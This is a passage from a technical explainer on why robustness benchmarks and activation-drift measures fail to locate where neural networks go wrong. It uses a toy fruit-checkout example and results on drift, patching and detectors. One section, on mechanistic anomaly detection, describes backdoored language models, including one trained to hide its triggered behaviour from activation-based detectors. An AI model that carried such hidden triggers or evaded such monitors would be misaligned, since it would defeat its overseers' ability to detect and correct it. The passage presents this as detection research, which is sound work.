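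In a similar test at the checkout, accuracy might be 92% on ordinary photographs, 88% with unusual backgrounds and 55% with fruit at unusual angles. The supermarket could respond by photographing more pears on their sides or asking customers to stand them upright. It would still need to check that the photographs taken at unusual angles didn't also differ in lighting or in the mix of fruit.

Other studies sort failures by the form of the output. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested eleven models that draw a box around a person in an image. They digitally added a patterned patch meant to hide the person from the models. They counted only images in which the model still found the person when the patch was plain grey, so that covering part of the person couldn't explain the failure. A model could fail by drawing no box, drawing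 one around the patch, or drawing one somewhere else.

The vision-language model InternVL3-2B failed on 57.7% of eligible images similar to those used to design the patch, nearly always by drawing no box. On street scenes, it failed 35.4% of the time, mostly by drawing a box in the wrong place. A car's software can react to a missing box but may act on a misplaced one as if it were correct, so the lower failure rate does not show that the model was safer on street scenes.

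These categories describe the input or the output. A photograph of a pear counts as "unusual angle" whichever classifier processes it. One classifier might get the pear wrong because its early layers don't detect the outline, and another because a later layer gives too much weight to colour. Both errors would lower the same benchmark score, and training on photographs of pears from more angles might fix either one.

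## Why these scores do not say where a model fails

A robustness benchmark scores a model using only its inputs and outputs. If two models give the same output for every input, they get the same score on every such benchmark, even if they work differently inside. Breaking the score down by corruption type or listing the images each model gets wrong would not distinguish them either, because those results come from the same outputs.

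### Two models with the same outputs

Suppose a checkout has to report the weight of some fruit. Its input is a pair of numbers (u, s), where u is the weight of the fruit and s is the weight of the bag, and the correct answer is always u. Nobody used bags when the training data were collected, so s was always 0. After the shift, every customer uses a bag and s is always 1. Two models have learned the task:

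| | First layer outputs | Second layer | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | u + s | Copies it | u + s |
| Model B | u and s, kept apart | Adds them | u + s |

Both models are perfect on the training data, and both answers are too high by 1 after the shift.

The two models differ in where an engineer could repair them. Model A's second layer receives only the sum, so the inputs (3, 0) and (2, 1) both reach it as 3. The correct answers are 3 and 2, so no change to the second layer alone can get both right. An engineer has to change the first layer, for example by setting its weight on s to 0. In model B, an engineer could change either the first layer to stop passing s on or the second to stop adding it.

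Subtracting 1 in model A's second layer would make every answer for fruit without a bag too low, even though the model would then score perfectly on a benchmark in which s is always 1.

If a layer counts as faulty when changing it could repair the model for all inputs, the faulty layer is the first layer in model A and either layer in model B. More test data wouldn't distinguish the two models, because their outputs would still be identical.

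Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove how general this is for two-layer linear networks, which compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁,

so an engineer can transform the hidden activations by Q, undo the transformation in the next layer and leave every output unchanged. Applied to model B, one such Q gives a model C whose first layer outputs u + s and u − s. Its second layer keeps the first number and ignores the second. In model B, one hidden neuron carries s, and setting its outgoing weight to 0 repairs the model. Model C has no such neuron. To recover u, its second layer has to average the two numbers, which means changing both weights.

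Braun and colleagues chose weights that made a network's hidden activations for a set of items form the shape of an elephant, while the network still solved its task. They also show that neither low error on new data nor robustness to noise in the inputs determines the hidden activations. A good robustness score is therefore compatible with many internal arrangements.

This freedom has limits. Networks that are robust to noise in their weights have to use activations that reflect the task. So do networks with the smallest possible weights, where the training data determine how similar the activations for any two inputs are. In the bag example, the solution with the smallest weights ignores s and doesn't fail. Engineers often penalise large weights during training, so real networks may be less arbitrary than the elephant example suggests. But even the smallest-weight solutions allow rotations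 of the hidden activations, which can change what each neuron does. The proofs cover only linear networks, though simulations gave similar results for non-linear ones.

Ordinary training can also produce networks with similar accuracy but different internals. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) compares two networks trained on the same task, each about 99% accurate. Each hidden neuron corresponds to a line through the input space, and the positions and angles of these lines clearly differ between the two networks. It is safer to infer internal differences from differences in behavior. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), if two models behave differently, their activations must differ in some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the whole difference. The difference in behavior does not show which layer that is.

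### More than one correct location

Model B has two possible repairs, so even someone who can see all its weights can't single out one layer as faulty. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found similar ambiguity in networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits, meaning subsets of a network's components and connections, could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

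*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuit-finding methods recover structurally different circuits that perform the same computation. It warns that researchers who speak of "the" circuit for a task may overlook others that are equally valid.

Some answers are still wrong, such as Model A's second layer. But researchers who say where a model fails need to state what makes a component responsible, and they should expect that more than one may qualify.

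### Missing labels and interchangeable models

Benchmarks also don't record where a model fails, for practical reasons. Each ImageNet-C image is labelled with its correct class, the type of corruption and the severity. OOD-CV also labels what is unusual about the photograph. Neither labels the layer responsible for an error, and nobody could do so in advance, because that layer depends on the model. Whether an answer is wrong also depends on the model, but a computer can check the answer against the correct class. There is usually no such reference for the responsible layer unless experimenters introduced the fault themselves.

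Benchmark designers also want to test as many kinds of model as possible. Li and colleagues gave the LAION-C images to convolutional networks, vision transformers, GPT-4o and 19 people, and could compare them all because they used only outputs. "Layer 12" refers to different things in a convolutional network and a transformer, and has no meaning for a person. Researchers outside OpenAI can't inspect GPT-4o's layers. A benchmark that required the location of a failure inside the model would have to exclude some of these participants or use a different answer key for each kind of model.

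### Detectors that read activations

Detectors also have this limitation, even though Mahalanobis distance, KNN and ViM all use activations and some detectors use many layers. A detector combines this information into one score for each input, and researchers usually choose the layer for how well it separates ordinary inputs from OOD ones.

How well a detector separates shifted inputs from ordinary ones at a layer does not show whether that layer is responsible for a failure. After an engineer repairs model B's second layer to ignore s, the model makes no errors. Its first layer still outputs s, which is 0 for ordinary inputs and 1 for shifted ones, so a detector there can reach an AUROC of 1. In model A, the first layer outputs only u + s, and it is the only layer where an engineer could repair the model. If u follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, adding 1 is hardly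 noticeable, and even a detector built to look for higher values in that layer would have an AUROC of only 0.53.

Research on real networks has mostly compared layers by how well they detect OOD inputs. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) calculated an energy score from every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Using the best hidden layer, chosen in hindsight, instead of the usual logits raised AUROC from 87.6% to 90.3% for near-OOD images and from 91.2% to 96.0% for far-OOD images. Later layers tended to be best for new classes and early layers were good candidates for corruptions, but no layer was best for everything. In some of the best layers, OOD images had lower energy than in-distribution images, so Guglielmo and Masana reported results for whichever direction gave better detection.

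The comparison ranks layers by how strongly they respond to blur, whether or not the classifier gets the images wrong. An early layer that responds strongly is still a reasonable place to start looking for the cause of errors on blurred images.

In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) choose layers without using any OOD images. They average the confidence scores from several layers of CLIP and pick the combination whose scores on ordinary images are the most concentrated. With one version of CLIP, this lowered average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%. The best combinations were similar for any one reference dataset but differed between datasets. This is a sensible way to build a detector, but they choose the layers before the model receives any shifted input, so the choice can't depend on which layer goes wrong.

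An older medical study shows how easy it is to misread a comparison of layers. In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures*, González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) used a network that outlines damaged areas in CT scans of the lungs. An encoder compresses the scan, and a decoder then produces the outline. They fitted Mahalanobis detectors to several of the network's layers and tested them on scans from two other collections and on artificially altered scans. The table gives AUROC for the convolutional layers.

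| Layer | Scans from other collections | Altered scans |
|---|---|---|
| First encoder block | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Sixth encoder block | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| First decoder block | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Sixth and last decoder block | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The detector clearly worked best in the middle of the network. The study didn't show that the bad outlines originated there, because it didn't change any layer to see whether the outlines improved. The detector also flagged many unfamiliar scans that the network had outlined well, and missed familiar scans that the network had outlined badly.

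With a second architecture, the best layer depended on the metric. AUROC was highest at the end of the first group of layers, where it was 0.94, compared with 0.84 near the end of the network. But detection error, which averages two error rates at a fixed threshold, was lower in the late layer (0.37) than in the early one (0.47). González and colleagues preferred the late layer. Both metrics were computed on the same network and scans, so the cause of the bad outlines must have been in the same place whichever metric was used.

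### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The strongest case for detectors comes from mechanistic anomaly detection, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022. Such a detector is meant to respond to how the model works, not just to how the input looks, and to flag an output that the model produced in an unusual way even if the output looks normal.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested the idea on models that had learned two ways to answer questions. The models were supposed to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice or one of 15 similar characters, and to follow an unreliable rule if it mentioned Bob or one of 15 others. The unreliable rule sometimes gives the right answer too. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among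 hard questions with new names.

An earlier version of the task used only the names "Alice" and "Bob". EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on it, but a detector could succeed just by noticing which name was in the prompt. Adding more names made the task harder on some datasets.

Some of the detectors used activations. Others used attribution patching, which quickly estimates how replacing one component's activation would change the output. Johnston and colleagues applied it to each attention head, estimating how the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the head's activation were replaced with its average. The table gives average AUROC across the tasks. Local outlier factor measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. Unlike the others, quantum entropy also uses the unlabelled test questions.

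| What the detector reads | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Estimated effects of heads | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The averages hide large differences. On addition, the best detectors reached an AUROC of 1.000 for both models. On questions about city populations, the average over detectors was 0.909 for Mistral and 0.494 for Llama, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob.

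The estimated effects come closest to locating a failure, because each head has its own number that a researcher could examine. But the detector returns only a single score for how unusual those numbers are as a group, so the information about individual heads is lost.

The layer listed as best for a detection method doesn't show where a model fails. For Llama on addition, that layer was 10 for Mahalanobis distance on activations, 16 for local outlier factor on the attention heads' effects and 31 for Mahalanobis distance on those effects. The same three layers are listed for a task about which hemisphere a city is in, where Llama never learned Bob's rule. That task therefore had no Bob-like behaviour to detect, and the AUROCs were only between 0.54 and 0.62.

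A single layer's activations can also reflect several differences at once. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's layer-16 activations for the population questions, the direction of greatest variation separated Alice-like from Bob-like cases, and the second largely separated the easy training questions from the hard test questions. An example can therefore be farther from the training data because its question is hard, because Bob is answering it, or both.

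A newer method avoids activations altogether. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how the loss on each input rises and falls. Inputs that the model processes in a similar way should react similarly. If ℓ_x is the series of losses for a new input and ℓ_z the series for a trusted example, the basic score is

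score(x) = average over trusted z of correlation(ℓ_x, ℓ_z),

and a low score suggests that something unusual is happening.

The main tests of the new method used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the input sets off. One language model had been trained to keep its activations looking normal when the trigger was present. On that model, Mahalanobis distance detected the triggered inputs with an AUROC of 0.660, while the new method reached 1.000. In another model, which had two backdoors, the correlations also separated the two kinds of triggered input. A single score per input cannot do this, and separating them could help an investigator group failures that have a common cause.

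It still doesn't identify the components involved, because the random changes affect many weights at once. The study does offer a partial account of where backdoors are, based on directions in which the weights can change without affecting ordinary answers. (The weight on s in the bag example can change this way, since s is always 0 in training.) In a network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to the weights on clean inputs, compared with 1,605 on triggered inputs. But each direction can mix weights from the whole network, so knowing the directions is not enough to identify the layer or neuron. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe mechanistic anomaly detection as a first step that flags suspicious cases for closer examination with interpretability methods, and they don't present the method as localisation.

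### Locating a shift among the inputs

Some methods return a location, but in the data rather than the model. *Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) compares two tables with the same columns, such as patient records from two hospitals. The task is to find the smallest set of columns whose removal leaves the remaining data with the same distribution in both tables. The paper's network, FSL-Net, summarises each column by its average, spread and other statistics, estimates the probability that the column has shifted, and reports the columns for which this probability is above 0.5.

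This is useful when a sensor breaks or a laboratory changes its equipment, because it shows which measurements to check. Given the checkout's data from before and after bags arrived, the correct answer would be s. But that answer is the same for model A, model B and the repaired model, which ignores s and makes no errors. FSL-Net can't distinguish between these three models because it never examines the model that uses the data.

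Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) come closer to identifying parts of a model in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A probabilistic circuit is a network that represents a dataset's probability distribution, and is unrelated to the circuits that interpretability researchers look for. Each node gives a probability for some subset of the input variables. The method compares each node's average output on a batch of new data with the average expected for ordinary data, then ranks the nodes by the size of the difference.

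When the circuit had learned handwritten zeros and received eights, the top nodes covered pixels near the centre of the image, where an eight has a stroke and a zero doesn't. Bhumika K and colleagues call such results localisation cues rather than causal explanations. The nodes are real components of the model of the data. If a separate classifier mistook the eights for zeros, the highlighted pixels would be the same whichever of its layers caused the error.

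## Measuring how far activations move, layer by layer

Detectors that use many layers combine their measurements into one score per input. Researchers can instead measure separately how far each layer's activations move when the input shifts. This movement is called internal drift. If the weights stay fixed, it comes entirely from the change in the input.

The result is a curve with one number per layer. Its peak does not reliably show where the model fails, because the peak can move when a researcher picks another distance measure, and later layers can enlarge a change that began much earlier.

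### Recording the activations

To measure drift at the checkout, an engineer could follow these steps:

1. Collect ordinary and shifted inputs. The best ones come in pairs that differ only in the shift, such as the same pear photographed under the old lamps and under the new ones.
2. Run all of them through the model and save each layer's activations. In a transformer, this also means choosing a token, such as the last one in the prompt, or averaging over several.
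3. At each layer, compute a distance between the ordinary and the shifted activations.
4. Compute the same distance between unrelated ordinary inputs, as a control.

Without pairs, the engineer has to compare two separate samples, which may differ in more than the lamps. If the shop fitted the lamps in autumn, the new photographs also show more apples, which will cause some of the drift.

### Choosing a distance

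For a pair with activations h and h′, the simplest measure is the length of the difference, ‖h′ − h‖, often divided by ‖h‖. Another is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between h and h′. Suppose h = (3, 4). If the shift doubles it to (6, 8), the relative difference is 1 but the cosine distance is 0. If the shift changes it to (4, 3), the relative difference is 0.28 and the cosine distance is 0.04.

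Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, gives an exact relationship between the two measures. If ρ = ‖h′‖ / ‖h‖ and c is the cosine, then

‖h′ − h‖² / ‖h‖² = (ρ − 1)² + 2ρ(1 − c).

The first term is the change in length and the second is the change in direction. For (4, 3), the length stays the same and the second term is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, which is 0.28 squared. The distinction matters because many transformers rescale activations to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward part, which removes any change in length alone.

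When shifted inputs are not paired with ordinary ones, movement has to be measured as a distance between the two groups. Mahalanobis distance, which is also used as a detector, can be averaged over the shifted inputs at each layer. It is scaled by the covariance of ordinary activations, which helps control for their normal variation.

A two-sample test checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution. One common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a kernel k, a function that gives a high value to similar activations. With ordinary activations x and shifted activations y,

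MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y).

MMD² is near zero when activations from different samples resemble each other as much as activations from the same sample do. Suppose a neuron outputs −2 and 2 for two ordinary photographs and 0 for each of two shifted ones. Both averages are 0, so comparing them would not reveal the shift. With k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), and counting each activation's similarity to itself, MMD² is 0.50 + 1 − 0.27 = 1.23.

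To turn MMD into a test, an engineer shuffles the labels "ordinary" and "shifted" many times and checks how often the shuffled labels give a value at least as large as the original labels did. Four activations are far too few for this test, but with many thousands it can detect differences too small to matter.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relationships among inputs instead of the activations themselves. Let X and Y hold the ordinary and shifted activations, with one row per input and each column centred on zero. The linear version is

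CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. As *From Charts to Atlas* (2023) explains, CKA lies between 0 and 1, and it doesn't change if one rotates all the activations or multiplies them by the same number. Researchers can use 1 − CKA as a measure of drift.

CKA can miss changes that affect the output. In the fruit checkout example, model A's first layer outputs u + s, the weight of the fruit plus the weight of the bag. When every customer starts using a bag, each activation rises by 1. Centring removes this rise, so CKA stays at 1 even though every answer is wrong.

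CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, because its formula squares each direction's contribution (*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, 2024). Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with variances of 10 and 1, and the shift replaces the second neuron's output with unrelated noise of the same variance. CKA is then 100/101, or 0.99, even if the next layer depends entirely on the second neuron. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes an experiment in which CKA stayed high even though removing some directions cut accuracy by more than 15%. It also describes the reverse problem, in which researchers set the CKA between layers to values they chose while barely changing the models' behavior.

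Papers that report CKA should also state which version they used, because *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that different versions give different results on the same data. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that CKA values have no intuitive meaning. A CKA of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing what value an unimportant change would produce.

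In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) compared CKA with two other measures. Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Shesha, Raju's own measure, checks whether the distances between pairs of inputs keep the same ranking. Raju injected increasing amounts of noise into 26 models that turn sentences into vectors. All three measures tracked the loss of accuracy about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.94. Almost any reasonable measure would do well on this test, because more noise both increases drift and reduces accuracy.

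The measures differed more when accuracy had barely fallen. In a test that altered the models' weights, Procrustes distance raised an alarm in 44% of the cases where accuracy had fallen by less than one point, compared with 7.3% for CKA and Shesha. (A figure in the same paper gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha.) The measures also gave different sizes for the drift in Llama models after instruction training, which also changes the weights: 34.0% by Shesha and 6.5% by CKA. Drift figures from papers that use different measures are therefore not comparable.

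### Comparing each layer with a control

Activations can have very different scales in different layers, even with a single measure. Suppose an engineer measures how far activations move in each layer of a three-layer classifier when the shop changes its lamps. As a control, they also measure the distance between the activations for photographs of unrelated fruit under the old lamps.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
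|---|---|---|---|
| Average drift when the lamps change | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average distance between unrelated ordinary photographs | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Ratio | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The ratio of movement to ordinary variation is highest in layer 1, where the new lamps move the activations twice as far as a change to a completely different fruit would. The raw movement is largest in layer 2, but activations there differ by 8 between ordinary photographs, so a movement of 4 is unremarkable.

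The answer also depends on the control. Suppose two photographs of the same pear under the old lamps differ by 0.4 in layer 1, 1 in layer 2 and 1.6 in layer 3. Dividing by these figures gives ratios of 2.5, 4 and 1.25, so layer 2 again has the largest. Unrelated fruit is the better control for checking whether the activations have left their usual range, while repeated photographs of the same fruit are better for checking whether the lamps had more effect than a slightly different camera angle. An engineer who reports a ratio should say which control it uses.

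Averages also don't show how much the distances vary. Cohen's d accounts for this by dividing the difference between two averages by a typical standard deviation. In layer 1, average drift exceeds the control by 0.5. If both have a standard deviation of 0.1, d is 5 and the two sets of distances hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d is only 0.25 and they overlap almost completely.

### Why the largest drift need not be the origin

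With fixed weights, no layer creates drift of its own. If δ_{ℓ−1} is the drift that enters layer ℓ, the drift that leaves it is

δ_ℓ = f_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1} + δ_{ℓ−1}) − f_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}),

starting from δ_0, the difference between the two inputs. Each layer can only enlarge, shrink or rearrange what it receives. In the example of the lamps, layer 2 turned a drift of 1 into 4, and layer 3 halved it. But layer 2 also enlarged the differences between unrelated photographs from 0.5 to 8. It multiplied ordinary differences by 16 and the effect of the lamps by only 4, which is why its raw drift is the largest and its ratio the smallest.

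Layers can also combine changes. If the new lamps raise the activations of two neurons by 1 each, a later neuron that adds them moves by 2, while one that subtracts one from the other does not move. A fall in the curve may therefore mean that two changes cancelled each other.

The ratio also does not prove that layer 1 causes the errors. When an engineer repairs the second layer of model B, the other model that weighs fruit, the errors disappear, but the first layer's activations drift as much as before.

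Researchers can test how well a drift curve indicates its origin by changing a model's weights at a known place and keeping the inputs the same. Part of the drift then has a definite starting point. If f′_ℓ is layer ℓ after the change, and h and δ are its original input and the incoming drift,

δ_ℓ = [f′_ℓ(h) − f_ℓ(h)] + [f′_ℓ(h + δ) − f′_ℓ(h)].

The first bracket is the drift that the layer creates, and the second is the drift that it carries on from earlier layers.

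Wu studied a 48-layer language model with a large memory table that feeds into layer 2. In one experiment, Wu trained only the table on word forms in seven languages, one after another, then measured how far the model's activations for general maths problems had moved. Because nothing else in the model had changed, all of this drift must have started at layer 2. Relative drift was 0% at layer 1, 4.3% at layer 12, 8.6% at layer 24 and 34.5% at layer 36, and it peaked at 36.4% in layer 48. The peak was therefore 46 layers away from where the drift started.

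The output of one part of a model can have a very large drift even if that part's weights never changed. The last layer's feed-forward part kept its original weights, and its input drifted by 22.2% while its output drifted by 74.5%. Wu divides each figure by the size of the activations at that point, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the amount of drift that the layer added.

Wu's other experiments used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights throughout the network. With one set of additions trained on all seven languages, drift on maths problems rose to 139% at layer 36 and then fell to 100% at layer 48. Merging a new set of additions into the weights after each language gave a final drift of 64%, compared with 97% for the shared set, but a lower CKA, at 0.13 compared with 0.37. Merging was therefore less disruptive than the shared set by the direct measure of drift,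 but more disruptive by CKA.

*ViT-AdaLA* (Li, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) changed every layer instead of one. It replaced the attention parts of a 24-layer vision transformer with linear attention, which needs less computation, and trained each replacement to imitate the original part when given the original input. Measured separately, the layers' errors ranged from 0.003 to 0.051 and added up to 0.35. With all the replacements in place, the error at the final output was 2.28. Each replacement after the first now received input that earlier replacements had altered, which it had not been trained on.

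The errors come from different places in the network and have different scales, so, as Li and colleagues warn, they do not show that the network amplified errors by a factor of 6.4. The experiment still shows that a network can have small errors in every layer and a large one at the end. Training the replacements to match the original attention parts lowered the model's score for outlining objects from 22.9 to 19.4. Training the whole network to match the original model's final output, without that first stage, raised the score to 52.5, close to the original model's 56.7.

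Which layers have the most influence on a network's output may also change with the input. Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, studied a small network that predicts the flow of a fluid. They slightly changed the weights of one layer at a time and recorded which layer had the greatest effect on each of seven physical quantities. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average position of the most influential layer was 5.7 over the full training period, 3.0 over a later part of that period and 2.3 for times beyond it. However, the ranking was unstable, since for six of the seven quantities over the training period, the top layer came first in only 23 to 35 of 100 trials. The study measured sensitivity to changes in the weights, which is different from activation drift.

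### Drift in models that fail

Drift would still be useful if it predicted errors, even without identifying their source. The evidence on whether it does is mixed, partly because "drift" means different things in different papers.

Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, compared consecutive layers for the same image. Arunan's spectral drift is the distance between the frequency patterns of their activations,

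D_k = ‖F(h_k) − F(h_{k+1})‖,

where F is a form of Fourier transform. The images were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so the study compared right and wrong answers, not ordinary and shifted inputs. Average spectral drift was 6.99 for images that a ResNet-50 misclassified and 6.86 for those it classified correctly. With 10,000 images, a difference this small was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but Cohen's d was only about 0.16. If both groups are roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55.

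Arunan also trained a detector on spectral and other features from five places in the network. Three training runs that differed only in their random seed had AUROCs of 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, averaging 79.0% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. The second run did no better than chance. In the run that scored 90.9%, leaving out the spectral features raised AUROC to 95.8%, so the detector's better runs are poor evidence for spectral drift. The comparison with simpler methods is also doubtful, because MSP scored 50.5% here but 84.8% when Krumpl and colleagues used it to find misclassified ImageNet photographs.

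Drift in attention gave stronger results. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, studied models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. When such a model produces a word, each layer distributes its attention over the parts of the image. If p_i(x) is the share that layer i gives to part x, the drift between adjacent layers is

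K_i = Σ_x p_i(x) log(p_i(x) / p_{i−1}(x)).

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, this gives 31 numbers per word. Wen and colleagues trained a small classifier on labelled examples to tell invented objects from real ones using these numbers. They added a second test that covers the most attended 30% of the image with grey and measures how much the word's probability changes. Attention drift alone gave an AUROC of 85.7%, the covering test alone gave 72.8%, and the two together gave 87.4%.

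The position of the largest drift contained little of this information. In another comparison, the detector reached 87.97% with the full sequence of 31 numbers, 78.20% with their average, and 72.68% with only the largest. The detectors in this comparison probably also used the covering test, since the paper elsewhere gives 87.97% as the score for the complete method. If so, the size of the largest drift added nothing to the 72.8% that the covering test achieved without it. In another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, drift was higher on average for invented objects around layers 8 to 16, but this pattern also spans many layers and does not show that one of them is responsible.

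In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied a model that controls a simulated robot. Covering part of its camera image with a black rectangle cut its successes from 57 in 100 attempts to 17. Mahato and Ren then tested whether they could use the model's activations to distinguish the last 15 steps before a failure from earlier steps in the same attempts.

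Mahato and Ren first took the difference between the average activations of failed and successful attempts, and scored each step by how far its activations lay in that direction. At layer 16, this score had an AUROC of 0.654. A linear probe trained on individual steps reached 0.972. But the attempts used for training and testing had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe's result may partly reflect the similarity between them. When they shifted the camera image sideways instead of covering part of it, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689.

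Even the stronger result would not make a practical alarm, because the probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed attempt when the threshold was set at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed attempts. The study also does not establish which layers carry the signal. The probe's AUROC was 0.952 at layer 8, 0.801 at layer 10 and 0.972 at layer 16, and Mahato and Ren did not test the other 29 layers.

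### Large movements, unchanged answers

If drift caused failure in any simple way, large drift would usually change the answer. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, using models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They altered each image without changing its content, then measured the cosine distance between the final-layer activations for the original and the altered image. As a control, they measured the distance between the original and other randomly chosen images. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-2B.

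| Change to the image | Answers that changed | Drift, as a share of the control | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved sideways or vertically | 6.2% | 4.1% | −3.88 |
| Padded or cropped | 6.5% | 4.6% | −3.77 |
| Rotated | 12.2% | 8.8% | −3.52 |
| Text added | 19.2% | 77.7% | −0.34 |

A negative d means that the drift was smaller than the control's. Adding text, such as a statement that the answer is B, moved the activations more than three-quarters as far as switching to an unrelated image, but changed only about 19% of the answers. Rotation moved the activations about a ninth as far as adding text did, but changed almost two-thirds as many answers.

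The 77.7% figure is an average over all the answers, with a standard deviation of 88.6 points, so a minority of very large movements could account for much of it. For example, drift of 20% for the unchanged answers and 320% for the changed ones would give about the same average. The activations were also averaged over an answer that the model wrote freely, so some of the drift may reflect different wording. But added text had the largest effect even at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. At that token, the average cosine between original and altered activations was 0.87 with added text and 0.99 when the image moved.

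Wani and colleagues interpret such drift as hidden instability. That is plausible for rotation, but a model that can read should represent the words on an image, and it can still answer correctly when it does. In that case, the drift might be a sign that the model is working properly. Drift may still matter, because in their results the changes that moved the activations further also altered more answers. In the Gemma 3 family, the larger model had more drift and more changed answers than the smaller one.

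In a similar case from Wu's experiments, the shared LoRA additions moved the activations for maths problems by 97%, more than either alternative, but the model became slightly better at predicting the reference solutions. Drift was a better guide to forgetting when Wu measured it on material the model had been taught. The further the activations for a language's test words moved after the model had learned that language, the more of it the model tended to forget, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

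The direction of drift helps to explain why its size can mislead. Suppose that the classifier prefers "pear" to "apple" by a margin m, the difference between their logits. If w_pear and w_apple are the rows of the last layer's weight matrix for the two classes, and the last hidden layer drifts by δ, the margin becomes exactly

m′ = m + (w_pear − w_apple)ᵀδ.

Suppose the difference between the two rows is (1, 0) and the margin is 1. A drift of (0, 10) leaves the margin at 1, while a drift of (−1.5, 0), less than a sixth as long, lowers it to −0.5 and changes the model's answer from pear to apple. An engineer can calculate this effect directly at the last hidden layer. A drift in an earlier layer passes through the later layers first, so the engineer has to change the activation and run the rest of the model to see how the drift affects the answer.

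## Testing whether a moved activation causes the failure

Activation patching is the standard way to change an activation and see how the answer changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual version, which overwrites some activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. Its other names include causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

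At the checkout, testing one component takes three runs:

1. Run the ordinary photograph, a pear under the old lamps. Save the component's activation and note the score, here the margin of "pear" over "apple".
2. Run the shifted photograph, the same pear under the new lamps, and note the score again.
3. Run the shifted photograph once more, but replace the component's activation with the saved one. The later layers recompute their outputs from there.

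Recovery is the share of the lost score that comes back:

R = (patched − shifted) / (ordinary − shifted).

*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) uses this formula with the same kind of score.

Suppose the last hidden layer has three neurons, one each for shape, colour and brightness, and the margin is shape − 2 × colour. The brightness neuron has zero weight in the margin.

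| Neuron | Ordinary | Shifted | Margin after restoring it | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | 2.5 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Colour | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Brightness | 2 | 9 | −1.5 | 0 |

The ordinary margin is 3 − 2 = 1 and the shifted margin is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, so the lamps lower the margin by 2.5. Restoring colour recovers 2.0 of that and changes the answer back to "pear". Restoring shape raises the margin a little, but the answer is still wrong. Restoring brightness has no effect on the margin, even though brightness drifts furthest.

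R can also fall below 0 or above 1, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. If the new lamps had raised shape to 4, the shifted margin would be 0. Restoring colour would then give a margin of 2 and an R of 2, while restoring shape would give an R of −1, because the drift in shape had raised the margin.

An engineer can also reverse the patch by injecting the shifted activation into the ordinary run. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes restoring as testing whether a component is sufficient and injecting as testing whether it is necessary.

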